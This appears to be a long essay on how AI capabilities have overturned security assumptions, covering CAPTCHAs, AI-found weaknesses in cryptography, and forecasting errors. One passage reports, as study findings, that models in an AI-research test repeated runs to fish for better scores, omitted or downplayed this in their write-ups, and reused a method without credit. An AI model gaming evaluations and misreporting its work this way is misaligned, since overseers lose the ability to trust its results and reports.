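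Maintainers' complaints have changed along with the models. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps run the Linux kernel, recalled that AI-written reports used to be obviously wrong and "kind of funny", until they suddenly became good. A good report takes longer to handle than a bad one because someone has to understand the flaw, judge its importance and fix it without breaking anything else. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes the result from the point of view of a volunteer on the Gentoo version of Linux, where "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers". Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Models can also draft fixes, but a volunteer still has to decide whether to trust them.

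A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench puts models in roughly the attackers' position by giving them the patch along with the flawed software. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build a working exploit from such public clues, which leaves users less time to update. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect any that they cannot patch or monitor. A bank with engineers on call at night can probably do this, but a small clinic with an old booking system and a part-time technician will find it much harder.

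## Security that rests on unsolved problems

Most organisations that relied on attackers' lack of skill never wrote that down, but the designers of two kinds of security system did, and deliberately built their systems on it. A CAPTCHA, the test in which website visitors read warped letters or pick out traffic lights, works only while programs are bad at it. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on nobody being able to solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Machines have largely overcome CAPTCHAs, and in 2026 they began to weaken parts of this encryption.

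### A pass mark for machines

In November 1999 the news site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best American graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote programs that voted for their own schools. Both schools finished with more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. Spammers also used programs to sign up for thousands of free email accounts.

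Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford told the story of the poll in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). They defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. Their exact definition has three numbers:

- at least a share α of people pass with a probability above β
- any program that passes with a probability above η can be turned into a solution to an AI problem that experts agree is hard and nobody has solved

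To illustrate with invented numbers, a test might meet the definition if 95 percent of people pass it more than nine times in ten and no known program passes it more than once in 10,000. A test can qualify even if a more successful program is possible, as long as nobody has one yet.

Von Ahn and his co-authors argued that people would gain whether the test held or failed. If it held, websites could tell people from programs, and if someone wrote a program that passed it, that person would have solved a useful problem in AI.

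The second outcome happened almost exactly as they described. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and it helped the company place nearly 100 million addresses on its maps. They also tested it on the hardest distorted text in Google's CAPTCHA, and it read 99.8 percent correctly. Although this helped people who use maps, website owners lost their protection against spammers. The argument also works best if whoever solves the problem publishes the solution, but a spammer earns more by keeping it secret.

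### Solving rates

Other researchers published their results too. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik tested early word puzzles in 2003, Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad tested Microsoft's sign-up page in 2008, and Andreas Plesner and colleagues tested Google's picture puzzles in 2024.

| Year | Test | Share a program solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | One distorted word | 92% |
| 2003 | Several overlapping words | 33% |
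| 2008 | Microsoft's distorted characters | Over 60% |
| 2014 | Google's hardest distorted text | 99.8% |
| 2024 | Google's street pictures | 100% |

Even the 33 percent success rate was a serious failure, because a program can easily try again. Microsoft had aimed for a rate below 0.01 percent, or about 10,000 attempts for each false account, but at 60 percent a program needs fewer than two.

Designers responded by making the tests harder, and people began to fail them. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got between 50 and 84 percent right, depending on the version. Programs described in the research literature scored 99.8 percent in under a second, so a website that made this test harder would have blocked its customers before it stopped the programs.

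### Judging behaviour, then bodies

Google announced a different approach in December 2014, citing its own 99.8 percent result. Many visitors now only had to tick a box, because the software analyzed their behavior before, during and after the click. A 2018 version showed most visitors nothing and gave each website a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the visitor was to be a person. Plesner's team found that the picture test, too, depended heavily on the visitor's cookies and browsing history.

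The barrier therefore now depends on a visitor having an ordinary-looking history rather than a skill that machines lack. This reduces visitors' privacy somewhat and penalises those who delete their cookies. It also conflates whether a visitor is human with whether the visitor is honest, since a person may now send an AI agent to book a train ticket for honest reasons, and a person at a keyboard may be a fraudster.

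Another proposal is to check once, offline, that somebody is a person. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described "personhood credentials". A government or other trusted body would issue at most one to each person, who could then prove to a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, has offered something similar since 2023 by scanning people's irises. Regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered it to stop.

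Adler's team based the idea on AI's inability, at the time, to pass for a person offline or to break the best cryptography. The first inability should last a while, given how slowly robots have improved.

### Easy to multiply, hard to undo

Cryptography rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved in practice. The best-known one concerns factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that RSA, a system Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, depends on this assumption.

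Multiplying the primes 59 and 83 to get 4,897 takes a few seconds with a pencil. Someone who knows only 4,897 and divides it by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on needs 17 divisions to reach 59. The owner of a miniature key built from these primes publishes 4,897 and keeps the two primes secret.

To send her the number 20, a stranger cubes it to get 8,000, divides by 4,897 and sends the remainder, 3,103. The owner can undo this because she knows the primes:

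- (59 − 1) × (83 − 1) = 4,756
- 3 × 3,171 = 2 × 4,756 + 1, so her decoding number is 3,171
- 3,103 raised to the power 3,171, divided by 4,897, leaves the remainder 20

Anyone who factors 4,897 can do the same sum and read her messages. A real key is a number of 2,048 binary digits, or bits, which is about 617 decimal digits, and trying primes in turn would never finish. Mathematicians have much better methods, and the time the best one takes on a large number N grows roughly as

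e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula starts from a recent record. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit challenge number. The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The rest of the table is roughly extrapolated and ignores memory.

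| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

A data centre with a million such processors would need about a million years to break the 2,048-bit key. Doubling the key length from 1,024 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion, but the owner's decoding work by only about eight. CAPTCHA makers had no such advantage, because every increase in difficulty made the tests harder for people as well as programs.

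But the table assumes that nobody finds a better method, and nobody has proved that none exists. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin bases confidence in RSA on people having studied factoring for about 350 years. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system would require solving a particular problem. But Hurst notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that how hard that problem is remains open. Von Ahn's team borrowed this form of argument for the CAPTCHA.

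Predictions of how hard such problems are have been wrong before. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years. RSA's inventors published a slightly longer number, with 129 digits, as a challenge, and volunteers factored it in 1994. The same year, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could factor numbers efficiently. No such computer exists yet, but cryptographers have been looking for "post-quantum" systems, based on problems that a quantum computer is not known to solve quickly.

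### What machines found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, whereas the software flaws that models had been finding were programmers' mistakes in code. One weakness was in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature, which is a way to prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review by the US standards institute, NIST. Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in it after about 60 hours of work that cost around $100,000. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

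The attack cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK, as Birch (2026) recounts in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

The second result concerned AES, which encrypts much of the world's data by scrambling it in ten rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the cipher's safety margin. The model sped up the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages, so it remains impractical. At first the model made no attempt, responding that nothing easy remained to be found in such a heavily studied cipher. This view presumably came from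 human experts, and a researcher had to prompt the model several times to look for something new.

In November, Google DeepMind reported two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA, one for forging signatures and one for factoring keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents worked with cryptographers, and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, says the computation fell by a factor of 3.5. The same reduction for a 2,048-bit key would still leave nearly 300 billion GPU-years of work. NIST had told US agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys by the end of 2013, so the new attacks mainly threaten equipment that nobody updated.

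On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The company said its method broke nothing in practice, and Bellovin joked that using it would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. But Anthropic also said the method left it "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

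### The warning of 2 December

By then rumours were circulating that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Elon Musk repeated them and that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the claim.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets and breaks other countries' codes, told operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use (advisory quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

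Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice research.

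The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but also saw no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

The American wording could also have a worse meaning. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggests that an attack might already work but cost so much that few organisations could run it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he also tried to work out which systems are affected. The NSA asked operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including most elliptic curves, but still allowed RSA and two larger curves. Elliptic curves rest on a different hardness assumption from RSA and protect most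 connections to websites. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

Ryan Hurst, another security engineer, read the same list with less confidence because the NSA's earlier guidance had already recommended RSA and one of the larger curves. Bruce Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him a widely used 256-bit curve was broken, though cryptographers call a system broken if any attack takes less work than expected, even an impractical one. On balance, this evidence favours Valsorda, but it is thin. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) suggests that the people who could settle the matter have agreed to keep quiet.

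### Publishing attacks, or not

Cryptographers normally publish their systems and invite everyone to attack them, so that weak ones fail before anybody depends on them. This worked for HAWK and for SIKE, an earlier post-quantum candidate that researchers broke in about an hour on a laptop in 2022. CAPTCHA researchers also published their attacks, which showed website owners that each test was failing, but the owners could only replace a broken puzzle with another that machines would soon solve.

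The December findings depart from this practice. In July Anthropic had asked how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw in a system already in use, and within months both companies had to decide. Publishing the method would have given it to criminals and foreign governments before anyone could replace the affected systems. But secrecy leaves administrators unsure what to replace first and prevents outside experts from checking how serious the problem is. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, first told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He then softened this to following the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

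Secrecy also helps only for a limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third could do the same without reading their methods. It is hard to know how long that will take, because outsiders can't tell how far ahead the unreleased models are.

Machines have also changed how strongly a failed attack suggests that a scheme is secure. Two years of expert review looked like decent support for HAWK until a model found an attack in 60 hours. The 350 years of work on factoring are far stronger evidence, but people did almost all of it without such models. Valsorda takes some comfort from the lattice result, since it suggests that the companies have been attacking the new standards and that this was the best they could find. That is reasonable, but companies rarely publish their failed attempts, so outsiders can't judge how hard they tried. Checking results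 is also slow. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in an attack that the model had found in a week.

### Margins and replacements

Safety margins have helped cryptography most. AES has ten rounds, and the best published attacks reach seven. RSA keys have grown from 512 bits to 2,048 or more, so a modest improvement in factoring does little damage. The 256-bit curves became popular because they were short and fast, but if Valsorda is right, their margin was too small. A margin protects against improvements of roughly the size its designers imagined, so it would not protect against a method as good as Shor's that ran on an ordinary computer.

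Designers can also avoid depending on a single assumption. A "hybrid" connection combines an old system with a new one, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. The NSA had long discouraged hybrids because they add complexity. Its December advisory accepted them, which Valsorda takes as a sign that the agency is in a hurry.

The last protection is a replacement system, which cryptographers had ready because they had spent years preparing for quantum computers, not because they expected AI to find weaknesses. The NSA encouraged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 advised those who had not yet moved to wait for post-quantum systems. NIST finished the first post-quantum standards only in 2024. Bellovin's history implies that if a model had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no carefully examined standard to switch to.

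Installing the replacement takes much longer than choosing it. The NSA has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The deadlines have been shrinking:

| Who | Earlier plan | Plan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 2035 | 2030 |
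| New US national security purchases | – | Post-quantum from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 |

NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. A website can often switch with a software update, but a satellite or a hospital scanner may have no way to accept one. Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit curve, has no owner who can order a change, and people who have lost their keys cannot move their coins to safer addresses.

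A website owner with a failing CAPTCHA could swap it in an afternoon, and the spam that had already got through did no further harm. Encrypted messages are different because an eavesdropper can record them now and decode them when a method becomes available. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a sum. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years an organisation needs to switch, and z the years until somebody can break the old system. The organisation is already too late for some of its secrets if

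x + y > z

A shop that must keep customers' orders private for two years and needs one year to switch systems is safe if the old system lasts more than three years. A hospital that must protect its records for 50 years and needs five to switch would need the old system to last 55. The hospital can try to switch faster, but it can't protect records that someone has already copied.

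## How often "machines cannot do this" has been wrong

Machines surprised people by acquiring skills in persuasion, programming and some of cryptography, but these cases don't show how common such surprises are. People still quote the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, because he was wrong, while hardly anyone quotes the engineers who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines. If, for example, people had made 100 confident claims in 2013 about what machines would still be unable to do today, and 10 had failed, a history of only those 10 would read as if all 100 had failed.

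The cases also overlap. Within about four years, language models passed false-belief tests, out-argued debaters, did a day's programming and proved famous theorems. These may be four separate misjudgements or a single failure to foresee what language models could do.

A fairer test needs forecasts that people wrote down in advance, about skills that nobody picked because machines had acquired them.

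### Dates from 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year. Each task received about 250 answers. The combined forecast gave most tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The table shows four that the researchers expected to take longer.

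| Task | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | No known case |
| Do a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Agents do the engineering, but have failed tests of open-ended research |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2045 | Partly reached |
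| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved, with a mathematician guiding the model |

The order of the forecasts is more revealing than their dates. AI researchers know better than almost anyone about Moravec's paradox, that a toddler's skills are harder to build into machines than an adult's. They still expected a machine to wire a house ten years before one solved a math problem that had gone unsolved for generations.

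It is tempting to say that they were 24 years out on the famous problem. But only three years have passed since the survey, so any long-dated milestone that machines have reached must have come early, and the ones that will come late can't show up yet. A better measure is the chance that the researchers gave to a solution by now. If the chance is the same every year and adds up to one half after 27 years, then the chance within three years is

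1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers disagreed widely and some expected a solution much sooner. Things with a 7 percent chance do happen, so this was a bad miss but doesn't make the whole survey worthless.

An earlier survey in the same series, from 2016, underestimated machines in one case and overestimated them in another. The researchers it surveyed expected machines to write a decent high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing it by the end of 2022. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years, but none did.

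The researchers have mostly revised their predictions towards earlier dates. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier predicted dates in the second survey and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year earlier. The predicted date for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six.

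Still, none of these dates is very reliable. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers how likely that machine was by certain years, and the other half in which year it would reach certain probabilities. The typical answer was 34 years away with one wording and 17 with the other. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part, though they looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found few.

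### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for x above about 2,700 the estimate is never wrong by more than

√x × ln x / 25.1

For x = 1,000,000, this allows an error of about 550. The formula gives 78,628 primes, 130 more than the true count of 78,498. A computer can check one number like this in moments, but it can't check every number, so the hypothesis needed a proof.

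In August 2026 Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but according to Anthropic it produced an unintended new result on a related question and offered to write it up. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the result raised a known lower bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, and quotes the company as not expecting those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Three months later there was a proof. The company may well have been right about those techniques, but anyone who inferred that the hypothesis would remain unproved for a few more years would have been wrong.

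Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers could easily confirm that the code stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly, because experts had already added that statement to Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

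Alpöge released the code for a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without a paper explaining it. The same day, Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without an error, and one checker verified the entire proof in under 28 minutes. For a while, people knew that the hypothesis was true but could not follow why.

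On a strict reading, this does not meet the survey's milestone, because Grace and colleagues asked about a machine that solves such a problem "without more input from humans". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied a key step near the end. The August result is closer to the researchers' idea of a machine that chooses its own theorems, because nobody had asked for it, but one result doesn't show that a machine does this "routinely".

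For someone who relies on a hard problem staying unsolved, the strict reading is no comfort. An attacker can guide a model too.

### Biologists and consultants

Biologists have made a similar misjudgement closer to their own work. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models acquired certain skills.

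The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models gained several skills, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect a model to match the best of five such teams until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thought models had probably also gained another of the skills.

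The experts had treated as a distant possibility something that was already true, or nearly true, when they answered. Their estimate of the risk could still be too high. In the 2025 laboratory trial, specialists in the same field overestimated how much AI would help beginners. Far fewer novices with AI finished the core tasks than the researchers had planned for.

In 2017, the consultancy McKinsey estimated when technology would reach human-level performance in various abilities. It moved many of those dates earlier in *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* compares the old and new median estimates.

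| Ability | Estimate in 2017 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | 2055 | 2025 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 |
| Coordinating with several others | 2045 | 2035 |
| Sensory perception | – | No change |

The revision also raised the share of employees' time that technology could in principle automate, from half to between 60 and 70 percent.

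A date of 2023 in a report from 2023 is more an acknowledgement that machines already had the skill than a forecast. These rows also shouldn't count as five separate errors, since the arrival of ChatGPT and its rivals prompted most of the changes. Only the date for social and emotional output can still be tested. McKinsey moved it 17 years earlier, to 2031, which may still be too late, at least for text. Health professionals were already rating ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic than doctors' in 2023, and by 2026 models were more persuasive than professional canvassers. In a hospital ward or a classroom, though, 2031 could easily prove too early.

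### Machines that arrived late

Optimists have also been wrong for just as long. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Chess took 40 years. Computers did not reliably discover important theorems until the 2020s, so people who dismissed that forecast were right for decades.

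Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that machines would do the work better than people within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only reading images. Software has become good at that, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the result.

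Overestimating machines can also do harm. If a hospital had followed his advice, it would now be short of doctors, and its patients would be worse off.

Driverless cars arrived later than their developers predicted. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car. Brin's prediction was about three years too early for part of Phoenix and much further off for most of the world. By then, Levy and Murnane's doubts about the left turn had also proved wrong.

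### What still stood at the last test

Physical work in cluttered places has resisted automation the longest. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a person wearing a headset controlled it through every chore, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Other robots were already working on their own by then. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, had shown one that tidied kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in before, though it often made mistakes. Both examples are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field, so robots may be able to do more now. Pinker's example of the dishwasher is less of an obstacle than it was, but a robot that did all the housework on its own would still be news.

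The other barrier matters more to people who worry about control, because AI that could invent better AI might improve very quickly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, no internet access and the task of inventing a language-model training method that beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

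GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to have been copied from older work. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own.

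The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of it, without acknowledging the source, but still fell short. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it and stopped after several poor results. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea they already knew, in addition to lacking ideas.

Epoch AI's test is only one piece of evidence, and it is harsh because it compared the models' best efforts with a human success good enough to publish. Nobody knows how many human teams spent the same money that year and found nothing. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors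 rejected both answers.

It is unclear how long this will last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR, reports that the skills AI research needs are also becoming harder to measure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by an Epoch researcher to hand his own job to AI, which failed every task. In October 2026, on a larger set of the group's everyday work, the best models met 65 percent of the standards on average. Turing's list of things people said a machine would never do included learning from experience. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game, a form of learning from experience that models had found hard.

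### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters drew very different conclusions from this record. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

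Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a much longer timeline in a debate later that month. He saw about a 20 percent chance that a rapid feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040.

Epoch AI's test fits Erdil's view better, but newer models had overtaken the ones it used by November. A company can also speed up its research a great deal by automating the engineering, which the agents did well, before any model can produce good research ideas. The two sides mostly disagree about how much automating the engineering alone can speed up research. The AI Futures Project's forecast has the advantage that it can soon be checked. If 2027 passes without such a system, the forecast will have been wrong, as Hinton's was about radiologists.

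### Reasons that lasted

The dates in these forecasts have been poor guides in both directions. The reasons behind them have been more useful.

Most of the claims that failed were based on how machines worked at the time. For example, people believed a car could not turn left by itself because nobody could write the rules for it. Such claims described existing methods fairly well, but a new method alone could make them wrong.

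Claims that machines are limited by matter, time or access have held up better. Cells take days to grow however good the advice is, and a campaign's chatbot can't persuade a voter who doesn't reply. Better reasoning may find a way around some of these obstacles, but it doesn't remove them.

The claim that a machine cannot do something because it lacks access can also become wrong, usually because people grant that access, for example by connecting a model to their bank account. The model doesn't have to improve for this to happen, and people can choose not to grant access.

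Claims about methods don't all fail quickly either. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but 2,048-bit keys that rely on that difficulty were still unbroken in December 2026.

Sorting the claims this way also has an obvious weakness, because the outcomes were already known and anyone can find a pattern afterwards. A proper test would be to sort today's claims and wait for the outcomes. If the distinction is sound, machines should invent a training method as good as the best human ones before they can wire a house. The AI researchers predicted the reverse order in 2023.

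## How threat models should treat capabilities judged impossible

Some forecasts of machine skills have been too early and others too late, so an engineer who writes "no machine can do this" in a threat model can't reliably predict when that will stop being true. She still has to decide how much to spend guarding against being wrong. The oldest method for deciding this came out of a dispute about a particle accelerator.

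### The chance that the argument is wrong

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists answered with detailed arguments that it would not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, praised the thoroughness of these arguments but pointed out that an argument gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the argument itself is sound. The full probability has two parts:

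P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, A means "the argument is sound", and the upright bar means "given that".

Suppose a bank's security team argues that the yearly chance of a large loss through its voice check is 1 in 1,000, because no machine can copy a customer's voice. Suppose also that the argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 30 percent if it is. These numbers are invented, but the sum is the same for any others:

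0.001 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0309

The risk is about 3 percent, thirty times the team's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The total would still be about 3 percent if the team did more work and lowered its own figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, or even if it called the loss impossible, since that only sets P(X|A), the chance of the loss if the analysis is sound, to zero.

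Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate roughly how often careful arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Claims about what machines cannot do have probably been wrong more often than biomedical papers, so 10 percent is not a pessimistic estimate of their error rate.

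Flaws can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

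Claims about machines have failed in similar ways. The belief that a car could turn left only if somebody wrote down the rules rested on a mistaken theory. Herley's model of fraud left out software that could research each victim. The closest equivalent to a calculation error is a badly designed test, such as the curtains question that made GPT-4 look unable to recognise a faux pas.

The chance that a safety analysis contains a mistake can be far larger than the risk it reports. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an older accelerator on Long Island, relied on an analysis that put the chance of destroying the planet with an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, over a million times the stated risk. The analysis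 did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the machine had been running for five years. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only ever observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Experts do not always allow for such errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who had worked on the Geneva collider's safety and spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

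### Does every remote fear then count?

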